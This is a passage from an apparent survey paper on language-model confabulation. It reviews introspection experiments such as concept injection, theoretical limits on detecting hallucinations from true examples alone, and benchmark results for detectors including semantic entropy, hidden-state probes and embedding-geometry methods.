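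In the transformer example, the model's description of itself is accurate but ungrounded. A transformer is the network design that most language models use, but the model describes itself as one because of its training, not because it inspects its own structure. A network of another design trained on the same text would probably describe itself the same way. The claim is not a confabulation, because the model has information to support it, like someone who knows their blood type from a hospital card.

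A model's claim about a single computation can be accurate by luck. Suppose a model carries the 1 when adding two numbers, but would have described this schoolbook method whatever it had done. Comparing the description with the calculation would only show that the description is accurate, so a test of grounding has to change the calculation and check whether the description changes too.

### Concept injection

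Lindsey tested grounding by changing a model's hidden states while keeping the text the same. The method, concept injection, uses the steering described earlier:

1. Record the hidden state at one layer just before the model answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average hidden state for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector *v* that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a thought into its network, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
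3. On injection trials, add αv to the hidden states at that layer, from just before the question to the end of the answer. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and identifies the concept correctly.

The order in step 4 matters because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text. This happened with some injections in later layers. In one trial the model wrote that it detected nothing, mentioned amphitheaters while describing its mental state, and then wrote that the word was out of place.

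Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model and one of the two best in the study, succeeded on about 20 percent of injection trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. A "yes" from this model is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model reports one in five of them, a "no" lowers the probability only from 50 to 44 percent.

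Lindsey tested whether the added vectors simply make the model more likely to say "yes" by injecting them while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers. The explanation in the prompt seems to matter, however. When he left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 injections produced an answer that suggested awareness of the concept.

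Even a successful trial verifies only that the model detected something and named it. The model often also said that the thought felt too intense, or described an emotional response to it. The experiment provides no evidence for these details, and Lindsey warns that the model may have made them up.

### Asking whether the model meant what it said

A user can sometimes write part of a model's answer for it, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually replied, correctly, that the word was an accident.

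He then repeated the test, adding the vector for "bread" to the hidden states the model had computed while reading the sentence. The model now accepted the word as its own more often and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the vector after the prefilled word did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its hidden states from before the word appeared, which is consistent with the network comparing the word with what it had been about to say.

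The text was the same with and without the vector, so, unlike in the word-pair tests of reality monitoring, looking back at the conversation can't explain the change. The altered answer was grounded, but it was false because the researcher had written the word. The invented reason was a confabulation in the sense familiar from Nisbett and Wilson's work, because it gave a plausible cause for something the model hadn't done.

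The test worked best with injections slightly past the middle of the network, whereas concept injection worked best about two-thirds of the way through. This suggests the two abilities rely on different mechanisms, so a model's success on one test is little reason to trust its answers on the other.

### Detecting a state or detecting an oddity

A model may report an injection because something about the trial seems unusual, without representing a change in its own hidden states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Introspect?* using open models, since outsiders can't change Claude's hidden states. They added a condition in which nothing was injected, but the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

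Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B detected some injections and gave few false alarms on ordinary control trials, but they also classified many of the obsession prompts as injections. Singh and colleagues then had the models choose among three answers: a change in the prompt, a change in the hidden states, or no change. Llama performed close to chance and mostly chose "hidden states", while Qwen most often chose "no change". Both patterns are consistent with a general sensitivity to irregularity.

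Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show that the models lack introspection. Someone can notice a pain, for example, and be wrong about its cause. They argue more broadly that a very simple mechanism can produce a correct report. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state exceeds a certain length would detect many injections without representing the state as its own.

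*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) separates detecting that a concept was injected from identifying the concept. In two large open models, wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, and correct identification dropped sharply when the steering stopped before the model responded. The study concludes that the models detect an anomaly and then guess its content, and that they guess correctly mainly because steering makes them talk about the concept. It compares this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, because the models attach a made-up explanation to a real signal.

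### Locating the change

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, a September preprint, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a task that needs no judge to interpret the answers. The model saw ten labeled words. The researchers either added a concept vector to the hidden state at one of the words or changed nothing, and the model had to answer with the label of the affected word or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier text as evidence.

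| Model | Correctly located injections | False alarms | Correctly located random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% | 0% |

The figures for located injections and false alarms are averages over six ways of labeling the words. Performance depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama gave false alarms on 87 percent of unchanged prompts. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in an earlier round, so the success rates don't apply to concepts in general.

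To find the mechanism, Zou and colleagues replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with outputs from another run. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model reported a position at all, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the gate heads received outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads received outputs from a run with an injection at another, the models named the router heads' position in 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position in 3 to 5 percent.

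With the gate heads set to their normal values, the models often answered "none" even though the router heads carried information about the position. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) had also described a two-stage process, in which early features that respond to the injection suppress later features that produce a default "no". Claude's refusals to answer questions about unfamiliar names seem to work in a similar way.

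Zou and colleagues argue that a general anomaly detector should have responded to random vectors of the same length, but these vectors produced no more position reports than unchanged prompts did. This rules out a detector that measures only the size of a change. It is weaker evidence against one that responds to effects later in the network, because a random vector may disturb later processing less than a meaningful one does. The two-stage process shows that the network does not translate the location directly into an answer, which the researchers themselves treat as indirect evidence for Lindsey's fourth criterion. It doesn't establish that the network represents the change as its own state.

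### Whether a model knows more about itself than an observer does

Injected vectors don't occur in ordinary use. For states that arise naturally, researchers often ask whether a model has privileged access, meaning it can report something about itself that an outside observer couldn't work out as well. Nisbett and Wilson asked the same about people when they compared subjects with observers.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with grammar. A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, so its preference between two nearly identical sentences is easy to measure:

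direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and calculated its preference for one answer over the other. If model A has privileged access, its answers should match its own sentence probabilities better than those of a near twin, B. The near twins included copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. If B were very different from A, A's answers could match its own probabilities better simply because the models differ, even without privileged access.

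Across 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, one model's answers matched another's probabilities better when the two models were more alike. After accounting for similarity, the researchers found no extra advantage when the answers and probabilities came from the same model. The correlation between answers and probabilities was also low, never above 0.25 even within one model. A second experiment, on choosing the next word, gave the same result, even for nonsense sentences, which have no right answer that all the models might have learned.

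The models were usually right about which sentence was grammatical. They seem to have relied on general knowledge of grammar, much as Claude relied on general knowledge of addition. But this is a null result for only one kind of knowledge, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger closed models might do better.

There is also evidence for privileged access. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained on the same facts. Song and colleagues object that the study didn't control for how similar the models were. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies (how they would respond to a prompt), although this ability doesn't transfer easily between tasks. Predicting a response also differs from describing the process that produces it. *Interventional Training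 Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (October 2026) leaves open whether models have privileged access before researchers train them for it.

### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, compared the network's activity during a task with its activity while describing that task. They trained models to choose products for fictional characters with hidden preferences. For example, Gregor Samsa might care a lot about a washing machine's noise and little about its price. Each product had five attributes, and its value to the character was

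U = Σ p(i) x(i), with the sum running over the attributes.

Here *x(i)* is the attribute's value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and *p(i)* is its hidden weight. The models learned only from choices between two products. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute, then compared the reported weights with those that best explained the model's choices.

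A 32-billion-parameter model learned to make good choices before it could accurately describe the preferences behind them. After 1,000 training steps, its choices reflected the hidden weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it reported barely matched its choices (0.25). By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences.

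The researchers then built 32 pairs of models. Each pair learned the same new character from the same data, starting from either the early or the late version. Both models chose well, but only the one built on the late version described its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much every part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing, giving a vector *a*, and how much it contributed to describing, giving a vector *b*. They compared these with

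similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the same parts contribute in the same proportions. The test was blind in the sense that the score didn't use the content of the descriptions.

The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones, but the groups overlapped. If the scores followed normal distributions with the reported spreads, an accurate model would outscore an inaccurate one in about 82 percent of random pairs. Atkinson and colleagues say the method distinguishes groups rather than individual models. They suggest that an accurate model with low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", one that describes its preferences correctly through an unrelated mechanism.

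Every accurate model came from the late version and every inaccurate one from the early version, so the score may partly reflect some other effect of longer training. A separate experiment supports the researchers' explanation that preferences must be stored early enough in the network for the model to put them into words. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model, its descriptions were markedly more accurate than when they also trained later layers.

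### Asking for a number

Some natural facts about a network also provide a known answer, as the hidden weights did in that experiment. Many recent models send each token through a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and a program can record which ones. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) reports that models can learn to answer questions about this routing, such as which expert ranked highest for the word "cat" at layer 17. No comparable record exists for a feeling such as happiness. Geiping points out that a probe for a feeling is itself an interpretation that researchers fit to examples.

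Researchers nevertheless ask models to rate their feelings, including in welfare assessments. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such ratings with probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and 100 ten-turn conversations per model. After each turn, they asked for a number from 0 to 9 and calculated

rating = Σ d p(d), with the sum running over the ten digits d.

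The question itself shifted the probe scores at the start of the reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with their values at the same position when the conversation continued normally. A question about the length of the previous answer caused an equally large shift.

Where the ratings and probe scores had a significant positive relationship, scores taken before the question explained on average 2 percent of the variation in the ratings, and scores taken after it explained 13.6 percent. The ratings depended partly on the internal states, since steering along a probe's direction moved the rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and feeling. But the rating was most strongly related to the probe for the same feeling in only 9 of the 32. In one Llama model, the wellbeing rating followed the interest probe much more closely than the wellbeing probe.

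The ratings therefore meet part of the grounding criterion but are poor measurements of the state a user wants to know about. The probes could also be at fault, because the researchers trained them on answers from models told to act happy or sad, and they may measure the tone of that performance.

### A reported feeling or dream

Suppose a model writes, "I felt uneasy while answering your last question." Before calling this confabulated, a researcher would need to:

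1. Find an internal state that could count as unease, identified by its effects on other behavior, such as avoiding a topic, rather than by what the model writes about its feelings.
2. Measure that state during the original answer, before anyone asks about it.
3. Change the state while keeping the text the same, and see whether the report changes. Controls should include random vectors, vectors for other feelings, and prompts that merely mention unease.
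4. Give the transcript to a similar model and see whether it attributes unease to the first model equally well.

If the state was absent, the report is false. If the state was present but the model would have reported unease without it, the report is accurate by luck and still a confabulation. A report that changes with the state but not with the controls is supported by evidence, even if the model adds invented details. Success in step 4 would not prove confabulation, because an observer can sometimes infer a real state from text.

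If researchers can't agree on what would count as unease in a network, they should treat a model's report of unease as unverified. Failing to find the state proves little, since they may have tested the wrong layer or direction. Even if the report passes every test, this would establish only that the model has a state that works like unease. Lindsey leaves open whether a model has any subjective experience.

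A model's claim that it dreamed last night is easier to assess if it means that something happened between conversations. An ordinary chatbot computes nothing for a conversation while it waits for the next message, and the provider could check its logs to confirm that the model was idle. The claim would then be false in the same way as the invented shifts on a youth crisis line. If the model means that it had something like imagery while processing a prompt, testing the claim would require the same measurements as testing a claim of unease. A more detailed report from the model wouldn't help, as with Schwitzgebel's dreamers.

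Repeating the question can't replace these measurements, because a model that has learned to write "I felt uneasy" in such conversations may do so in every sample, whatever its hidden states were. Disagreement between samples is more informative. If they all continue from the same conversation, the states before the question are the same, so incompatible descriptions of those states can't all be right. But the disagreement doesn't show which description is wrong. A state that arises while the model writes its reply could also differ between samples, so conflicting descriptions of it could all be right.

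A web search would find people describing unease, and perhaps the company's view on whether its models have feelings. These pages might show where the model learned the sentence, but they contain no record of the model's hidden states when it answered the user's question.

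## What detection without a referent can and cannot establish

When nobody can look up a claim, a detector has to rely on what it learned from other claims. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) proved in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that, under idealized conditions, training such a detector on true statements alone is usually not enough, while training it on labeled true and false statements always is.

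### Learning from true statements alone

Their proof concerns a game. Let X be a list of all possible statements, and let L₁, L₂, … be sets of statements, each standing for one way the world might be. One of these sets, K, contains exactly the statements that are true, but the detector doesn't know which set it is. G is the set of everything a language model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. At each step, the detector:

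1. receives one true statement from K;
2. asks, for finitely many statements, whether the model can output them;
3. answers "hallucinates" or "does not hallucinate".

The true statements can come in any order and can repeat, but each must appear eventually. The detector succeeds "in the limit" if, for every K, G and order, its answer is right from some step onward. It doesn't have to identify that step.

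In 1967 E. Mark Gold posed a similar problem, in which a learner sees the same stream of true statements and has to name K. Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 exactly when this is possible. Each set Lᵢ must have a tell-tale, a finite set Tᵢ of its own members such that

no set Lⱼ in the collection satisfies Tᵢ ⊆ Lⱼ ⊊ Lᵢ.

No smaller set inside Lᵢ contains the whole tell-tale, so a learner that has seen the tell-tale can guess Lᵢ without risking a guess that is too large.

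Suppose the statements are numbers and Lᵢ contains the multiples of *i*. The number *i* is a tell-tale by itself, because any set in this collection that contains *i* also contains all its multiples. The learner can guess that *i* is the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, and this guess is correct by the time *i* appears. Detection is therefore possible for this collection by Karbasi and colleagues' own theorem, although they present it as an example where detection is impossible.

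The theorem is that a collection allows detection from true statements if and only if it allows identification. The proof that identification implies detection is simple. If a learner can identify K, the detector takes the learner's current guess at each step *t* and checks the first *t* statements in X. It answers "hallucinates" if the model can output any of them that lies outside the guess. Once the guess is right and the search has gone far enough, the answer stays right.

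For the other direction, suppose a detector exists. At step *t*, the learner takes the sets among L₁, …, Lₜ that contain every statement shown so far. It runs the detector on each set as if that set were a model's output, and names the first one that passes. A set that lacks a true statement is ruled out when that statement appears. A set that contains all of K plus other statements is equivalent to the output of a hallucinating model, so the detector eventually rejects it. Only finitely many sets come before K in the list, so the learner eventually settles on K.

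### A collection that defeats every detector

Now let the collection contain every finite set of positive whole numbers, plus the set of all positive whole numbers, and let the number *n* stand for the statement "Case number *n* exists". A model that can output every number then hallucinates if there are finitely many cases, but not if every number has a case.

The set of all numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers is itself a smaller set in the collection. A direct argument shows how this defeats a detector:

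1. Show the detector the number 1 again and again. If this went on forever, the true set would be {1} and the right answer would be "hallucinates". A successful detector must therefore give that answer at some step.
2. As soon as it does, show it the number 2 again and again. The true set could now be {1, 2}, so the detector must answer "hallucinates" at some later step too.
3. Continue with 3, 4 and so on, moving to the next number each time the detector answers "hallucinates".

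Every number eventually appears, so the true set is the set of all numbers and the correct output is "does not hallucinate". But the detector has output "hallucinates" infinitely often, so it never settles on the correct output.

Unlike a complete register, examples never show that no real case is missing, because the next example might be one the detector hasn't seen. Identification from examples therefore fails for many collections of languages. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026) notes that it fails even for the collection of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize.

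### What labels add

In a second version of the game, the stream contains every statement in X, each labeled "true" or "false". The detector answers "does not hallucinate" until it sees a statement labeled false that the model can output, and "hallucinates" from then on. If only cases 1, 2 and 3 exist, the label "false" on case 4 is enough to decide the answer. This method works for every countable collection.

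This detector compares the model's output with a growing list of known errors. It doesn't learn what false statements have in common, so it would miss *Bourguignon* until someone labeled it. The proof works because the stream eventually labels every statement, which no real training set does. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that labeled errors are necessary, but their theorem supports this only for collections that fail Angluin's condition.

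Unlabeled pairs of true and false statements can be less informative than true statements alone. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that see pairs containing one true and one false statement, with no indication of which is which. Suppose that either the statements a₁, a₂, … are all true and b₁, b₂, … are all false, or the reverse. A learner given a single true statement can tell which possibility holds, but the pairs {a₁, b₁}, {a₂, b₂}, … fit both, no matter how many the learner sees.

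Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) reached a parallel result for text generation in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. For most collections, a large class of models, including next-token predictors, can't learn from true statements alone to produce the full range of true statements while avoiding false ones. Adding false examples makes this possible for every countable collection.

### How far the theorem reaches

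Karbasi and colleagues assume that every statement is either true or false, that the true examples contain no mistakes, and that the detector has unlimited time and computing power. They also leave out prompts. These assumptions mostly make the detector's task easier, which strengthens the negative result and weakens the positive one.

A single mistake in the examples can make detection impossible, and real training text contains far more than one. In another of Li and colleagues' cases, every statement is true except one, which the learner has to find. If the stream of supposedly true statements may contain one error, it can include every statement, whichever one is false, so the learner cannot identify the exception.

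The game also tests whether the model can ever output something false, which users seldom want to know. Lee, for example, needed a verdict on one case. The formula for token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so a model can output any statement unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. Without such a cutoff, the answer is "hallucinates" before the game begins.

True examples are enough, in the limit, to judge a single statement. The detector can answer "false" until the statement appears in the stream and "true" afterwards. This rule is eventually right about any statement, but it rejects true statements that haven't appeared yet, such as one about a real village baker with no trace on the web. The theorem therefore doesn't show that an individual confabulation is undetectable. It also doesn't rule out a detector that is usually right, which is what the AUROC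 measures. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs, whether it can tolerate wrong labels, and whether detecting only that hallucinations exceed a certain density is easier.

### Training labels as indirect grounding

Obeso and colleagues' probe for invented entities takes only hidden states as input, but it still depends on an external referent because web searches produced the labels used to train it.

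A probe can therefore learn the mistakes of whatever source labeled its training data. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that wrong training labels made supervised detectors worse and that wrong test labels distorted their measured performance. It also found that labels from a language model made detectors based on language models look better than they were. Shamsi (2026), in *Density Ridge Selective Prediction for LLM and VLM Hallucination Detection*, notes that supervised probes get sharply worse with few labeled examples.

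In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detectors on six question-and-answer collections. On HaluBench, a collection labeled by an automated judge, two kinds of supervised probe had an average AUROC of 0.88 across 12 open models. A version of SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers, averaged 0.56. But when they trained one of the probes on HaluBench and tested it on the other five collections, its AUROC was only 0.48 to 0.60, so the labels helped with similar material but hardly at all elsewhere.

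Even the HaluBench result should be read with caution, because a control that compared only the wording of answers also reached 0.77 there for the main model. The reported results for another collection, RAGTruth, are inconsistent. In the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57, but in the results table one supervised method scores 0.78.

This notion of grounding is arguably too broad. A thermometer calibrated in ice water can later measure the temperature of a room, and a probe may likewise respond to a state that accompanies invention, including in cases nobody has checked. A probe's verdict is therefore more than a stored search result. But calibration gives a reason to trust a reading only where the instrument works as it did during calibration, and the HaluBench probe's poor results elsewhere suggest that probes often do not.

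### Whether semantic entropy needs labels

Semantic entropy looks like a counterexample because it can be computed without truth labels. The program that compares answers may have been trained on labeled examples of entailment, but those labels describe how two sentences are related, not whether either is true.

Repeated samples can even prove something about errors without any labels. If a question has only one right answer, then at most one group of answers can be right, so

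share of wrong answers ≥ 1 − (share of the largest group).

Sampling can prove that some answers are wrong, but it can never prove that any are right. In the earlier example of ten answers about the judge in *Bourguignon*, the largest group of matching answers contained four, so at least 60 percent of the ten were wrong, whether or not there was a judge at all. If all ten had agreed, the bound would have been 0 percent, and all ten could still have been wrong.

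Most users want more than this bound. They want to know whether an entropy of, say, 0.5 nats justifies a warning. A program can set a threshold without truth labels, for example by flagging the tenth of answers with the highest entropy. The cutoff that Kossen and colleagues used to train their probes doesn't need them either. These thresholds identify the answers that vary most, but someone has to check a sample of the flagged answers to find out how many are wrong.

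*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) shows that labels can add little to building a detector. Its detector compares the entropy of a new answer with a reference distribution. The AUROCs of the versions built with and without labels differed by no more than 0.001. The researchers still needed labels on the test answers to calculate either AUROC.

Validation also has to be repeated for new kinds of questions. Suppose a threshold catches every confabulation that varies between samples and misses every stable one. In a test set where 10 of 100 confabulations are stable, it catches 90 percent. If 60 of 100 are stable in a new subject, it catches only 40 percent, and this drop can't be detected from the entropy scores alone.

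Semantic entropy therefore limits the argument about indirect grounding without refuting it. A detector can rank answers without truth labels, but measuring how reliable the ranking is requires them.

### How existing methods handle confabulations

Kim and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how existing methods handle confabulations as opposed to other errors. They tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They gave the methods only the original questions, then broke down the results by their three labels: confabulation, semantic illusion and expressed uncertainty.

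Seven of the methods use some measure of uncertainty to detect hallucinations. The table gives their average results under both labeling schemes, first without and then with the instruction permitting "I don't know". A score closer to 1 means the detector rates the response as more likely to be a hallucination.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer-only: average score** | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
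| **Answer-only: missed** | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| **"I don't know" permitted: average score** | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| **"I don't know" permitted: missed** | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

The detectors missed an average of 50.4 percent of the confabulations that remained when the models could say "I don't know", but they differed widely, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. These remaining confabulations were only 4 percent of the wrongly answered questions.

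The miss rate rose from 34 to 50 percent because the labels changed, not because permitting "I don't know" made the detectors worse. The detectors were tested on the same questions under both schemes, and their miss rate for confabulations and expressed uncertainty combined stayed at about 33 or 34 percent. Most of the former confabulations moved into the expressed-uncertainty group, leaving the errors that the model asserted under every instruction, which the detectors were worst at catching.

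Kim and colleagues go somewhat too far in concluding that these detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty, which they don't count as hallucination. They label a question as expressed uncertainty if the model admits doubt under any tested condition, so the model's original answer may have been a confident error. Most of the questions with this label under the second scheme had been labelled confabulations under the first, and a detector would have been right to flag those answers. The high scores show that the detectors respond to questions on which a model can be made to admit doubt.

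Different signals worked best for different errors. Methods that read uncertainty from the wording of the output detected expressed uncertainty best and confabulations worst. Methods that used internal states did best on confabulations, which they detected more often than semantic illusions. But each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to more than one group.

Correcting a confabulation was harder than detecting it. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 2 to 4 percent of the confabulations. Only the three methods that supplied external knowledge corrected a meaningful share of the confabulations they flagged, about 20 percent, and they too did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that it matters whether the added material contains the missing fact.

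Both models are far smaller than current frontier models, which may make different errors. All the questions had known answers, so the correction rates may not carry over to invented cases, where there is no fact for an external source to supply. The study didn't test fiction or models' reports about themselves.

### What the geometry of a text reveals

Some detectors need only text, not repeated answers or access to the model's internal states. Marín (2026) tested two of them in the preprint *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*. A separate network, called an encoder, turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors with a small angle between them.

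One detector needs a source document, or context. For a question *q*, a context *c* and a response *r*, it calculates

SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c),

where θ is the angle between two vectors. If the response lies 40 degrees from the question and 30 degrees from the context, the ratio is 1.33. A value above 1 means that the response is closer to the document than to the question, which Marín takes as a sign that the model used the document. On 10,000 examples from a collection called HaluEval, the average was 1.18 for grounded responses and 0.91 for hallucinated ones. The AUROC was between 0.78 and 0.82, depending on the encoder. But the ratio measures closeness in meaning, so a response that copied the document and changed one date would probably pass.

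The other detector works without context. It takes the direction from the question's vector to the response's vector, δ, and compares it with the average direction, μ, in a set of verified question-and-answer pairs:

Γ = δ · μ, with both vectors scaled to length 1.

A value near 1 means the response departs from the question in the usual direction for a correct answer. The calibration uses only true examples, which the theorem shows is not enough for a guarantee, but the detector could still do better than chance.

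This detector had an AUROC of 0.96 on 142 confabulations written by hand for the study, such as fabricated institutions and invented mechanisms. It did much worse on three human-labeled datasets built by other researchers, with an AUROC of 0.70 on expert questions, 0.65 on general questions and 0.58 on biographies, the last of which was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

It also failed on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions with true answers and popular false ones, where its AUROC of 0.54 was again indistinguishable from chance. A classifier trained directly on the vectors reached 0.73, but Marín traced this to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be longer and more hedged than the false ones. He concludes that geometry can't detect a wrong detail that fits the topic, because the encoder places it where the right detail would be.

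The detector would probably miss *Bourguignon* for the same reason. Marín counts invented entities among the errors it can find, but his examples introduced strange content, while an ordinary surname in a well-formed citation closely resembles a real case. The detector also takes only text as input, so it has the same limit as any other rule that judges from text alone whether a name refers to anything.

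The study also shows how prompted fabrications distort benchmarks. HaluEval contains wrong answers that ChatGPT was told to write. Marín's context-free detector had an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.99 when he calibrated and tested it on the same part of HaluEval, but only about 0.5 when he tested it on a different part. He argues that such data captures how a model writes when asked to fabricate, which may differ from how it writes when it makes an ordinary error. The criticism also applies to his detector that uses context, since its results come from HaluEval too.

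Hussain and Kantarcioglu found a related problem. Four of their six collections, including HaluEval, put a correct and a false answer in the same prompt. On HaluEval, comparing the words of the answers gave an AUROC of 0.98 without access to the model. One of their probes scored 0.96 there, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

### Matching methods to the missing referent

The four kinds of missing referent differ in where labels come from and in what a detector can establish. Registers provide labels for things that don't exist, such as invented cases. A sealed settlement provides no labels while sealed, but researchers could test a detector on settlements that courts later opened. For fiction, the story can supply the labels, provided there is also a label for questions the story leaves open. For a model's reports about its own processing, researchers can create a known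 answer by changing a hidden state.

| Missing referent | Method | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The thing does not exist** (*Bourguignon*) | Search of a complete register | Absence from the register, and so nonexistence | Inventions that have entered the register |
| | Repeated questions about details | Invented details that vary | Stable fabrications; it can also flag real but obscure things |
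| | Probe of hidden states | Unfamiliar names and errors like those in its training data | Inventions that have become familiar |
| **The thing is out of reach** (a sealed settlement) | Repeated questions or a probe | Signs that the model had no support for the claim | Whether the claim is true |
| **The thing is fictional** (Sherlock Holmes's address) | Check of the request and framing | Whether the writer offers the text as a story | False claims about the real world that readers take from the story |
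| | Comparison with the story | Conflicts with the text, and answers to questions it leaves open | Errors that depend on background facts outside the text |
| **The claim concerns the model's own processing** (carrying the one) | Measuring and changing hidden states | Whether the report matches the state and depends on it | States that researchers can't identify, and whether the model has any experience |
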